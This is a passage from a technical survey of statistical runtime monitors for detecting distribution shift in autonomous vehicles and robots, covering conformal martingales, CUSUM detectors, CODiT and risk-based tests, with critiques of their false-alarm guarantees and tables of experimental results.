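The second detector uses a one-class network, deep SVDD, that produces one score per frame, so the detector has to combine evidence from several frames. It applies the same mixture to the p-values of the latest $N$ frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the result exceeds $\tau$. At the start of a run, random p-values fill this window.

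Cai and Koutsoukos chose a short window because consecutive frames resemble one another, and a product over the whole drive would keep growing even under nominal conditions. The window also discards losses accumulated over a long nominal drive, which can slow detection. Liu and colleagues found that, for the taxed bet of Shaer and colleagues, the median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 nominal observations, or 200 seconds of video at 20 frames a second.

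### The braking test

The test consisted of 200 simulated braking episodes. Each began with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m from the obstacle. The rain setting started between 0 and 10. It began to rise between frames 10 and 30, by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and stopped rising between frames 90 and 110. It stayed within the training range, which ended at 20, in 108 episodes and exceeded it in the other 92.

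Both detectors raised an alarm in all 92 episodes with heavier rain. The table shows the false alarms in the 108 nominal episodes and the average delay, counted from the frame when the rain setting passed 20.

| Detector | $N$ | $\delta$ | $\tau$ | False alarms | Delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
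| Autoencoder | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| One-class network | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| One-class network | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| One-class network | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| One-class network | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| One-class network | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| One-class network | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

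The delays range from 0.6 to just over one second. A car still travelling at 97 km/h covers 16 to 28 m in that time. Much of the delay comes from the test scenario, in which the rain thickens gradually. After 18 frames the rain is only 2 to 9 points above the training range, and the images may still look nearly normal. A sudden change would be easier to detect. With $N = 10$ and the settings that gave no false alarms, either detector needs only about five frames with the smallest possible nonzero p-value to raise an alarm.

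Cai and Koutsoukos ended each run at the first alarm, so the experiment measures how early the alarm comes but does not show whether a fallback controller could still have stopped the car.

### Why the false-alarm counts carry no guarantee

Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\tau$ and $\delta$ with a simple search for settings whose average delay was below 25 frames. They mention no separate episodes for this search, so they may have used the same 200 episodes to pick the settings and to judge them. Even without that problem, 108 episodes are few. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.7 percent, or one in every 37 stops, 108 independent nominal episodes would still pass without an alarm one time in twenty.

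The autoencoder's CUSUM has no proven false-alarm bound, although it has the same form as the conformal CUSUM described earlier. Each frame multiplies the evidence by $M_t e^{-\delta}$, and an alarm at $\tau$ corresponds to a threshold of $e^\tau$. If $M_t$ averaged one on nominal frames whatever came before, setting $\tau = 42$ would give a false alarm in a 140-frame stop with probability below $10^{-16}$. In the experiment, 2 of 108 nominal episodes produced a false alarm.

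Dependence among the reconstructions explains at least part of this gap. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the $N$ reconstructions are exchangeable, so their p-values are independent and uniform. However, the reconstructions are independent only given the frame. All $N$ errors depend on how well the network can reproduce that one image, so a nominal frame with an unfamiliar road sign can produce $N$ small p-values at once.

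In the extreme case, the $N$ errors are equal. Suppose a nominal frame then gets a p-value of 0.05 on every reconstruction. One nominal frame in twenty is at least that strange, so the value of a fair bet can be at most 20 on average for such frames. The mixture's value is 34 with five reconstructions, about 2,100 with ten and about 12 million with twenty, because it counts the same evidence $N$ times. The search compensated with a larger $\delta$, which rose from 5 at $N=5$ to between 16 and 18 at $N=20$.

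The one-class detector has a similar problem across frames. With $N = 20$ and $\tau = 16$, the martingale must exceed $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million, to raise an alarm. If the p-values in a window were independent and uniform, the probability of this would be at most one in 8.9 million. At about 140 frames per episode, the 108 nominal episodes contain roughly 15,000 windows, so the expected number of false alarms would be below 0.002, but one occurred. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that p-values within a window need not be independent, and they use the martingale as a convenient way to detect many small p-values.

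The p-value formula omits the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator, so a p-value can be zero, which makes the martingale infinite. This would also happen about once in 2,041 nominal frames, or about seven times in 15,000. The best settings raised no false alarms, so the code presumably replaced zeros with a small positive number. Adding the 1s would have made this unnecessary.

### Computing time

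On a desktop computer with a graphics processor, the autoencoder detector took a median of 18.7 ms per frame with 5 reconstructions, 37.4 ms with 10 and 75.2 ms with 20. The braking system receives a frame every 50 ms, so with 20 reconstructions the detector could process only every second frame, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the execution times as much smaller than the sampling period. Among settings without false alarms, going from 5 to 20 reconstructions shortened the detection delay by only 1.4 frames, or 70 ms, and added 56 ms of computing to every frame.

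The one-class network was the better of the two designs on this test. It took 2.2 ms, compared with 3.9 ms for the network that estimates the distance, and gave the shortest delay without false alarms, 13.29 frames. Its running time did not depend on the window length because the detector only adds the newest p-value and drops the oldest.

These times depend heavily on the hardware. A one-class network of almost the same design took 41 ms in a later comparison on a single processor core.

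### Painted lines on the road

The second experiment used an end-to-end controller, a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. It was trained on 14 hours of human driving in the simulator. An attacker can make a car with such a controller follow a chosen path by painting black lines on the road.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 episodes of a right turn, varying the position and angle of the lines. The car crashed in 69 of them. Their method detected the attack in all 105 episodes, including the 36 without a crash. They leave open how to tell from the images alone which attacks cause a crash, and how the detectors would perform against an attacker who designs the lines to deceive them as well.

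The perfect detection rate means less than it seems, because the paper reports no false-alarm count for drives without painted lines. The experiment also used little data. Its 633 images without attacks were split at random into 506 for training and 127 for calibration. If neighbouring frames from the same drive landed in both sets, the calibration images were near copies of training images and their scores were too low, so an ordinary new drive could also look out-of-distribution.

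### Detectors that also identify the cause

Two later papers kept the reconstructions, the martingale per frame and the CUSUM, but made the score depend on the component's task. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) looks for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to produce a wrong output. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) looks for changes in the data. Both train an autoencoder that predicts a numerical output as well as the image, so the predicted output also affects the score. The 2021 paper repeats the argument that independent reconstructions give independent p-values, so the objection above applies to it too.

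Other researchers used β-VAEs and computed the score from the latent variables instead of the reconstruction, which saves running the decoder. The training objective of a variational autoencoder has one term that rewards accurate reconstruction and another that keeps the distribution of each latent variable close to a standard normal. A β-VAE multiplies the second term by a factor $\beta$. With $\beta$ somewhat above one, a few latent variables tend to carry most of the information, and each may respond mainly to one feature of the scene, such as rain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2020) selected a variable sensitive to one such feature and tested it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) studied how efficiently a detector of this type runs on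 a robot.

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) combined the latent score with a martingale. They wanted an alarm that also identifies the feature responsible, so that a car could, for example, switch from its camera to radar in heavy rain. They trained a network with 30 latent variables and $\beta = 1.4$ on 4,000 simulated images and kept 2,000 more for calibration. They ranked the variables by how much each one's response varied across scenes with different rain or different brightness. Five variables formed the main detector, and the variable most sensitive to rain and the one most sensitive to brightness each formed an additional monitor.

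If the encoder gives a latent variable the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for a particular image, its contribution to the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard normal distribution, and the score is its average over the selected variables. The detector computes a p-value, again without the added 1s, and applies the simple mixture to the last 20 frames. It then feeds the logarithm of the result into a CUSUM with $\delta = 14$ and $\tau = 100$. Since each p-value stays in the window for 20 frames, the CUSUM counts it up to 20 times. No bound on false alarms would hold for this combination even if the p-values were independent and uniform. Ramakrishna and colleagues set the constants by trial runs.

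The detector was tested in CARLA on a car that steered itself at a constant 0.5 m/s and took 13 images a second. Each scene lasted 20 seconds. Conditions stayed nominal in one scene. In the others, the rain, the brightness, both, or the road left the training range after 2 seconds. When the detector raised an alarm, control passed to the simulator's autopilot, which uses the simulator's information instead of the camera. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 96.98 percent over three of the scenes. The average delay was 12.6 frames, or almost a second. At 0.5 m/s the car moves about half a metre in that time, while the braking car at full speed would cover 26 m.

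The monitors for single features mostly worked. The rain and brightness monitors each responded to their own feature but not to the other. On a new road with familiar weather, the main detector raised an alarm while both feature monitors stayed below their thresholds. However, the network separated the features poorly, scoring 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the separation measure used to choose it.

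The latent detector needed 2.5 GB of memory, while separate one-class networks for rain and brightness needed 6.4 GB, and that gap would widen with each additional feature. The latent detector was slower than simpler ones, however. On one processor core it took 74 ms per frame, less than 3 ms under the interval between images, compared with 41 ms for a one-class network and 53 ms for an autoencoder with reconstruction. Its detection delay was similar to theirs, which was about 11 frames for the one-class network and 13 for the autoencoder.

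Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the detector on nuImages, a dataset of real driving images recorded at two per second. They trained it on scenes with both traffic and pedestrians and tested it on 70 images that lacked one or the other. It flagged 65 of them and missed the first five because it had not yet accumulated enough evidence. It raised no alarm on 30 nominal images, but these came from a single scene exactly as long as the detector's window. The researchers call the results preliminary and report that it is hard to find long recordings in which only one feature changes.

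### Monitoring whole episodes

Researchers at Stanford University moved from comparing frames to comparing whole episodes, such as an aircraft's taxi run. Separate runs under similar conditions are much closer to exchangeable than consecutive frames are. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) replace the conformal p-value with a network that predicts which of two episodes is newer. The network receives one new episode and one randomly chosen old episode, in random order. If nothing has changed, its prediction is correct with probability one half. It trains further on the new data after every episode, so it can learn to recognise a shift that nobody anticipated.

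A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so the capital stays the same on average if both are equally likely. The alarm threshold of 100 is meant to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 1 percent. The proof requires each guess to have an even chance of being right given all the earlier guesses, but Luo and colleagues show this only for each guess by itself. Because the guesses share one pool of old episodes, some of the dependence described earlier for fixed calibration sets remains.

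Even a network that always guesses correctly needs 13 episodes to reach a capital of 100, and the capital grows in the long run only if more than 62 percent of the guesses are correct. Luo and colleagues therefore propose the method for gradual change between episodes, such as when a fleet's cameras degrade, and say that it should not trigger a safety response within an episode. In simulated aircraft taxiing and on a free-flying robot in a laboratory, the method was up to eleven times faster than a baseline, and it raised the alarm before a failure in every experiment with a shift.

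Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several of these monitors at once to find the cause of an alarm. One tracks the camera images and another tracks the aircraft's estimated deviation from the runway's centre line. A degraded camera should change only the images, and the remedy is a new sensor. If the aircraft is at a new airport, both should change, and the remedy is more training data. The table gives the average number of samples before the alarm over 100 simulated trials.

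| Change | Recency prediction | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera images | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |

Neither method raised a false alarm within 200 samples in the trials without a change. At 14.92 samples, the recency monitor was close to its minimum of 13. The conformal martingales in this comparison used scores based on distances to the nearest examples, which often work poorly on images. Hindy and colleagues did not test a conformal martingale with a learned score like those of Cai and Koutsoukos, so the gap may be due more to the score than to the betting method.

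### Predicting unsafe behaviour

Work from 2025 and 2026 has partly moved away from detecting unusual inputs. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule that requires it to keep a minimum distance from every obstacle. A network predicts the next five positions, speeds and headings from the last five, and the monitor computes how much distance would remain beyond this minimum. It raises an alarm if this amount is smaller than a safety margin.

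The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts to recent errors instead of assuming exchangeability. The monitor records how far past predictions were too optimistic and sets the margin at the $1-\delta_t$ quantile of those errors, where $\delta_t$ starts at 0.1. After a prediction whose error exceeds the margin, $\delta_t$ falls by 0.0045, which widens the margin. After any other prediction, it rises by 0.0005. The two changes balance when one prediction in ten fails, so the long-run failure rate approaches 10 percent however the data change. The guarantee is weaker over short runs. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in the first experiment, the margin is only guaranteed to suffice at 79.5 percent or more of the steps.

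Lin and colleagues also save the trajectories that the network predicts badly and train additional predictors on them. They tested the monitor in simulation on a one-tenth-scale race car that steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor, and on a race car among other vehicles. Each cell in the table gives recall (the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted), then precision (the share of alarms followed by a violation).

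| Condition | Prediction alone | With margin | With margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 lidar rays missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Strong lidar noise | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Five other vehicles instead of one | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With both additions, the alarms came on average 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, of a possible five, but some of them were false. In traffic with five other vehicles, about four in ten alarms were false, and the method does not bound that share. With missing lidar rays, the margin alone caught only 56 percent of the violations, so a vehicle encountering this fault for the first time would have had much less protection than the last column suggests.

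The monitor also assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. The braking car's distance estimate was wrong in the rain, and a monitor given that estimate would have predicted a safe stop. Lin and colleagues' method therefore could not have replaced a monitor of the camera images in that case.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) instead tests whether a model of the system still predicts its behaviour. The model gives probabilities for the next state, and the monitor bets against them as the states arrive. The monitor does not need exchangeable data, because the model describes how each state depends on the last. For a camera-based car, an engineer would first need a trustworthy model of how the car's state changes and a way to observe that state without relying on the camera network.

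## Correlated sensor frames and other breaks in exchangeability

The frames of a control loop are not exchangeable, even when every component works as it should, for three reasons. First, neighbouring frames resemble one another, because a car at 97 km/h moves only 1.3 m between them and an unusual road sign can stay in view for half a second or more. Second, the controller's actions affect its later inputs. If it brakes late, the next images show the obstacle closer than usual, and a car that drifts off centre keeps receiving off-centre images until it steers back. Third, an episode has phases. A braking manoeuvre starts with a distant obstacle and ends with one that fills the image, so the same frames in reverse order would not show a nominal stop.

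Phases alone can cause a false alarm. Suppose the reference set starts empty and grows with each frame, and the score rises steadily as the obstacle appears larger. Every frame then has the highest score so far, so the $t$th p-value lies between 0 and $1/t$. With the power bet $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, the capital typically passes 100 at the ninth frame, less than half a second into an ordinary stop.

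### Ten copies of one p-value

An artificial stream illustrates the effect of resemblance between frames. It consists of independent, uniform nominal p-values, each repeated ten times, as if each scene lasted half a second. A single chance p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the capital by 5 ten times in a row, so a capital of one passes 100 at the third copy and reaches 9.8 million at the tenth.

At the end of each block of ten, the capital is the tenth power of the fair capital, which is what a gambler would hold if she had bet on each p-value once. The capital reaches 100 once the fair capital reaches $100^{1/10}$, or about 1.58. For this power bet, the probability that the fair capital ever reaches a level $c$ above one is exactly $1/(2c)$, because its average value at the crossing is $2c$. The false-alarm probability is therefore 0.5 percent without the copies and 32 percent with them. To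 get back to 0.5 percent, the engineer would have to raise the threshold from 100 to $100^{10}$.

Repeated frames also weaken the guarantees of rules that control the average run length. When each frame appears ten times, a CUSUM threshold of one million corresponds to a fair threshold of about 4, so the guaranteed average run length falls from one million frames to about four blocks, or two seconds.

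An engineer who checks the p-values one at a time will not notice the problem, because each is still uniform and a histogram over many drives would be flat. The product fails because it counts the same evidence ten times. Luo and colleagues make the same point about images from one aircraft run, where several unusual images may be no more evidence of a shift than one.

### Reconstructions, windows and thinning

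Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors each include an attempted remedy. The autoencoder detector bets on several reconstructions of one frame, but because they all come from that frame, their p-values behave much like the copies in the artificial stream.

The one-class detector's sliding window prevents a lucky block from inflating the capital for the rest of the drive, but it does not reduce the dependence among the p-values inside the window, because frames from the same second resemble each other most.

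Thinning the stream, for example by betting only on every tenth frame, preserves the original guarantee under a strong condition. If nominal frames all have the same distribution and frames at least ten apart are independent, the thinned stream is exchangeable. In the artificial stream, thinning removes exactly the copies. On a real drive, however, weather, light and route link frames that are minutes apart, and no amount of thinning removes the phases of the episode. Thinning also slows detection considerably. With one p-value every half second, the power bet needs 1 to 1.5 seconds to collect three p-values of 0.01, and a car at 97 km/h covers 27 to 40 m in that time.

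### Scoring the order of the frames

A different approach is to measure the dependence between frames. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022; published at a conference in 2023) scores a window of 16 consecutive frames by whether they follow one another as they do in nominal driving.

One method trains a network to recognise which of five versions of a nominal window it is seeing: the original, one with every second frame skipped, one with the frames shuffled, one with them reversed, or one with only the second half reversed. The nonconformity score is the network's prediction error, which should be low on nominal windows and high on others if the network has learned how nominal scenes move. This helps detect a frozen camera, for example. Each image is ordinary on its own, but sixteen copies of it look the same shuffled, reversed or untouched, so the network cannot tell the versions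 apart.

At runtime, the detector processes each window as follows:

1. It picks one of the five transformations at random, applies it and computes the score.
2. It ranks the score among calibration scores, with the added 1s, to get a p-value.
3. It repeats both steps $n$ times, each time with a different calibration set. In the driving tests $n$ was 20.
4. It combines the p-values by Fisher's method. With $t = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, the combined value is

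$$t \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}$$

5. It flags the window if this value is below the chosen level $\epsilon$.

For example, p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 combine to 0.031. Kaur and colleagues make the calibration windows independent by taking only one random window from each recorded drive, and they repeat the draw for each of the $n$ sets.

Their proof that a nominal window is flagged with probability at most $\epsilon$ has a gap. It treats the $n$ p-values as independent because the program draws the transformations and the calibration windows independently. But all $n$ p-values describe the same window, and all $n$ calibration sets come from the same few drives. As with the reconstructions, the p-values are independent only conditional on the window and the drives. In the extreme case where all 20 p-values are equal, Fisher's method at the 5 percent level flags every window whose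 p-value is below 0.25, which is one nominal window in four.

Kaur and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on recordings of real cars that either drove straight or skidded. With one window from each of 14 calibration drives, the rate stayed far below $\epsilon$ at every level from 0.05 to 0.5. No p-value in this test could be lower than 1/15, and p-values this coarse make Fisher's method conservative. When the team used all overlapping windows from 34 drives, about 862, the average rate matched $\epsilon$. Both checks used $n = 5$, while the detection tests used $n = 20$, where shared evidence distorts the false-alarm rate more.

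Even a correct proof would cover only one window. Kaur and colleagues state that a guarantee for a sequence would need a new calibration set for every input, which is too slow in real time, so they reuse the same sets. A stop of 140 frames contains 125 overlapping windows, and about six would be flagged on average at the 5 percent level.

The weather tests in *CODiT* used 33 clear-day drives recorded in the CARLA simulator, 20 for training and 13 for calibration, and 27 others with gradually worsening weather added by image-editing software. The table gives the paper's results. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a shifted window gets a stranger score than a nominal one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The "flagged" column is the share of shifted windows that CODiT detects when its limit lets 90 percent of nominal windows pass (the paper's text gives 95 percent). The delay is in windows.

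| Condition | AUROC, reconstruction | AUROC, latent variables | AUROC, optical flow | AUROC, CODiT | CODiT flagged | CODiT delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 53.56 | 92.07 | 84.21 | 99.71 | 98.57% | 0.15 |
| Fog | 52.02 | 41.02 | 86.09 | 99.66 | 98.05% | 0 |
| Snow | 53.23 | 97.52 | 95.91 | 96.67 | 86.47% | 0 |
| Night | 50.86 | 95.57 | 75.07 | 98.94 | 94.55% | 1.41 |

Cai and Koutsoukos developed the reconstruction detector, and Ramakrishna and colleagues developed the latent-variable detector. The optical-flow detector measures apparent motion between frames. CODiT was best except in snow. The reconstruction detector did little better than guessing in this comparison, but the same design detected all 92 heavy-rain episodes in its developers' own braking test, so the ranking may depend a good deal on the scenario and on how carefully the competing detectors were tuned.

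The short delays come from a limit that flags one nominal window in ten or twenty, an alarm rate no driver would tolerate.

The two image-by-image detectors did poorly on drives in which the simulated camera froze. CODiT beat the optical-flow detector on those drives and on 100 recordings of skidding cars. On the skidding recordings, its AUROC was about 85 to 88 with three transformations and 90.78 with all five. The method also works without images. On walking data from 5 healthy people and 27 patients with neurological diseases, its AUROC with 16-step windows was 83.85, compared with 76.23 for a simpler method, although the simpler method did better on one of the three diseases.

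Each p-value takes about 3 ms to compute, and the time grows in proportion to $n$. Twenty p-values take about 60 ms, more than the 50 ms between frames in the braking system.

### Merging windows that depend on one another

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), the journal successor to CODiT, extends the method to recordings of any length. The extended method computes Fisher's combined value for each sliding window, then merges the values with a rule such as the harmonic, arithmetic or geometric mean or the Bonferroni method. The aim is to bound false alarms over the whole recording.

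The arithmetic mean shows how a merging rule can tolerate dependence. A product of bets is fair only if each p-value is uniform given the earlier ones. An average of bets is always fair, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however the terms depend on one another. Take the betting function

$$f(p) = \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(1 - \frac{p}{\epsilon}\right) \text{ for } p < \epsilon, \qquad f(p) = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

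which averages one. If the mean of the p-values is at most $\epsilon/2$, the average of the bets is at least $1/\epsilon$, and a nonnegative quantity with mean one gets that high with probability at most $\epsilon$. Twice the mean is therefore a valid p-value under any dependence. In the artificial stream, averaging the ten copies of a factor of 5 gives 5 instead of 9.8 million.

Guarding against every kind of dependence makes the test weak. The averaging method rejects at the 5 percent level only if the average p-value is 0.025 or lower, so nearly the whole recording has to look unusual. The Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows, can reject on the basis of a single window, but in a 140-frame stop that window needs a p-value below 0.0004.

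A merging rule can only be as good as the values it merges, and Fisher's values have the gap described above. A merged value also bounds the chance of a false alarm for only one look at the recording. Recomputing it after every frame adds another chance of a false alarm each time, so a bound on the chance of any false alarm during a drive would have to account for all those looks.

### Predicting which episode is newer

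Luo and colleagues' recency predictor, first posted in 2022, avoids correlated frames by drawing one random image from each episode, which discards about 29 of every 30 images in their simulated taxi runs.

The training program holds back a random set of the old images and splits the rest into earlier and later ones. A small network learns to tell the two groups apart. When a new episode ends, the program pairs the episode's image with a held-back one and bets on the network's guess as described earlier. It then adds the new image to the later group and trains the network a little further, which took under two seconds on a laptop.

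For their main test, nightfall, Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 aircraft taxi runs between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., trained on the 639 runs before 5 p.m. and then streamed the evening runs in order. An aircraft steered by a neural network trained on morning camera images consistently ran off the runway after about 6:20 p.m. The two conformal martingales scored each image by its distance to the nearest earlier image, one using raw pixels and the other using features from a pretrained network.

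| Monitor | Average episodes to alarm | Missed in 100 trials | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 p.m. |
| Conformal martingale, network features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 p.m. |
| Conformal martingale, raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 p.m. |

The recency monitor also detected a camera knocked askew in all 100 trials, after 21.8 episodes on average. In 300 trials of 200 episodes each without a change, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67 percent, which is below the limit of 1 percent. One conformal martingale also raised two false alarms, and the other raised one.

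In the hardware test, a floating robot docked with a visual target while the researchers covered the target with one more white strip after each episode. The recency monitor raised an alarm at episode 21 and the robot failed at episode 30, by which time neither conformal martingale had reacted. The recency monitor's advantage is smaller on less demanding data. It needed 16.4 wines on average to detect the change from white to red, while the conformal martingale needed 22.1. On lightly compressed photographs it was slower than the martingale with network features, needing 316 images rather than 36.

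The false-alarm proof establishes even odds only for each guess by itself, which is not enough to support Luo and colleagues' claim that the capital is a martingale whenever the guesses are exchangeable. Suppose a single coin toss before deployment decides whether all guesses will be right or all wrong. The guesses are exchangeable and each is right with probability one half, but the capital passes 100 at the 13th episode in half of all runs.

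In practice the effect is probably small. If the network essentially ranks images by one number, the 213 held-out images typically shift the odds by about two percentage points, far too little for the capital to grow in the long run. The two false alarms in 300 trials fit this estimate.

A more serious risk is that episodes are not exchangeable either. In the trials without a change, all runs took place in the morning at random times. A real fleet meets conditions in order, with runs getting darker each evening. A network that keeps training could learn that darker runs are newer and repeatedly guess correctly, even if the aircraft had trained on many nights.

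### Calibrating the capital on whole episodes

An engineer can also keep every frame and stop treating the capital as winnings from a fair game. The capital is then only a score for the episode, and the engineer uses recorded nominal episodes to set the alarm threshold.

The engineer fixes the monitor's score, reference scores and betting rule, then runs it on $m$ new nominal episodes, restarting the capital at one each time and recording the largest capital reached in each. For a false-alarm level $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest of these maxima, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$ rounded up. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital exceeds this threshold. If a new episode is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability of any false alarm during the episode is at most $\alpha$.

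This argument places no condition on the frames within an episode, which may be near copies, react to the controller and pass through phases. The statistic need not be a martingale either. For example, the argument would give a false-alarm bound for Cai and Koutsoukos's CUSUM, which has no proven bound. If they had fixed all other settings beforehand and set the threshold at the statistic's highest value in 108 fresh nominal stops, the next nominal stop would have raised a false alarm with probability at most 1/109.

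Correlated frames still require a higher threshold. In the artificial stream with tenfold copies, a 1 percent level gives a threshold of at most about $10^{17}$ when there are plenty of calibration episodes. The power bet then needs up to 25 frames with a p-value of 0.01, or 1.25 seconds, to raise an alarm. Those 25 frames make up two and a half blocks, close to the three strange frames the bet needed when frames were independent.

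The guarantee is narrower than Ville's inequality. It covers one episode at a time, so false alarms add up over a fleet's drives. It also averages over the calibration episodes the engineer might have recorded. A level of 1 percent needs at least 99 calibration episodes. With 99 independent ones, the finished monitor has a 5 percent chance of a true false-alarm rate above 3 percent.

The weak point is deciding which episodes count as nominal. Ninety-nine stops recorded on one road in one afternoon provide little information about stops elsewhere. If the manufacturer updates the controller, the car's camera records different images even in the same weather, and the engineer has to record new episodes.

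A second conformal test martingale can run across episodes. Each episode's score is the largest capital reached during it, and the rank of that score among those of earlier episodes gives a p-value. The original theorem applies to these p-values as long as the episodes are exchangeable. This slower monitor suits gradual changes across a fleet, while the threshold within each episode handles sudden ones.

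### Tests that replace exchangeability

Work from 2025 and 2026 weakens or replaces the null hypothesis of exchangeability. Exchangeability is a symmetry, since reordering the data doesn't change its distribution. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction* (Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) builds conformal test martingales for other symmetries, such as invariance under rotation, which holds for the distribution of independent Gaussian errors with equal variance.

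Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz's method compares the newest observation with the values that the symmetry could have put in its place. When the symmetry holds, the observation's rank among these values, with ties broken at random, is again uniform and independent of the earlier ranks, so the betting game and Ville's inequality work as before. The symmetry at each moment must contain the earlier ones and leave future data unchanged. They also prove that, against one particular alternative, no other test accumulates evidence faster on average.

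For a control loop, one usable symmetry is swapping whole episodes of equal length while keeping the order of frames within each. This reproduces the episode-level martingale and permits any dependence within an episode. A finer symmetry would allow faster alarms, but an engineer would have to argue that nominal driving has it. How to choose the score for symmetries other than reordering is also an open question.

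Monitors that bet against a model of the system's next state, such as those in the 2026 work on robust stochastic models, do not assume any symmetry in the data, but their false-alarm bound depends on the model's accuracy. The adaptive safety margin of Lin and colleagues requires neither a symmetry nor a model, but its long-run guarantee does not bound the chance of a false alarm in a given drive.

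## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Even when exchangeability is a good description of normal operation, a departure from it may be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) object that a conformal test martingale reacts to all kinds of shift, including those that don't reduce a model's accuracy, and that needless alarms cause delays and raise the cost of deployment. They also show that the martingale can miss a harmful shift if the stream had already shifted at its first observation.

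### Two drifts that look alike

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier that sorts points in a plane into two overlapping classes. Under training conditions, 25 percent of the points belong to class 1. The best classifier for those conditions misclassifies about 33 percent of class 1 and 6 percent of class 0, so its overall error rate is 13 percent. The error rate rises as class 1 becomes more common, even though the distribution of points within each class stays the same. A change in only the class proportions is called a label shift.

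The monitor used the simple mixture of power bets with a growing reference set. It scored the classifier's mistakes by the probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one. Each scenario had 50 runs. The error rates in the table follow from the class proportions.

| Share of class 1 in the stream | Error rate | Behaviour of the martingale |
|---|---|---|
| 75% throughout | 26% | No growth |
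| 25% for 100 points, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | Only a small fraction of runs raised an alarm |
| 10% to 45%, up 5 points every 75 observations | 9% to 18% | Weak response |
| 50% to 85%, up 5 points every 75 observations | 19% to 29% | Much the same weak response |
| 10% to 90%, up 20 points every 150 observations | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

The two slow drifts produced similar martingales, although Podkopaev and Ramdas count the drift that ends at 18 percent as benign and the other as harmful. An error-based score alone therefore could not separate them.

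Part of this failure comes from the design of the simulation. A stream with 75 percent class 1 throughout is exchangeable, so a valid test of exchangeability that uses only the stream cannot reliably detect a problem. The martingales started with no reference scores, or with 100, while the competing risk test had 1,000 labelled points from training conditions. A calibration set from those conditions would have made the first shifted observations look unusual and the harmful drift stand out more than the benign one.

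A calibration set still does not give the test a tolerance for small shifts. With a large fixed reference set, a small lasting rise in the error can eventually push the capital past any threshold, though later than a large rise would. The penalty that Shaer and colleagues apply to each bet would act as a tolerance if an engineer set it higher than the calibration error requires. But that tolerance would apply to the shift in the average p-value, which is hard to translate into an acceptable error rate.

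### Testing the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore change the null hypothesis. They choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and call its expected value the risk. Their null hypothesis is that the risk in deployment exceeds the risk under training conditions by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, and they count a shift as harmful only if the increase is larger.

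The engineer first uses labelled data held back from training to compute an upper confidence bound $\hat U$ on the original risk. As labels arrive in deployment, the program updates a lower confidence bound $\hat L_t$ on the current risk. This second bound is a confidence sequence, so it holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

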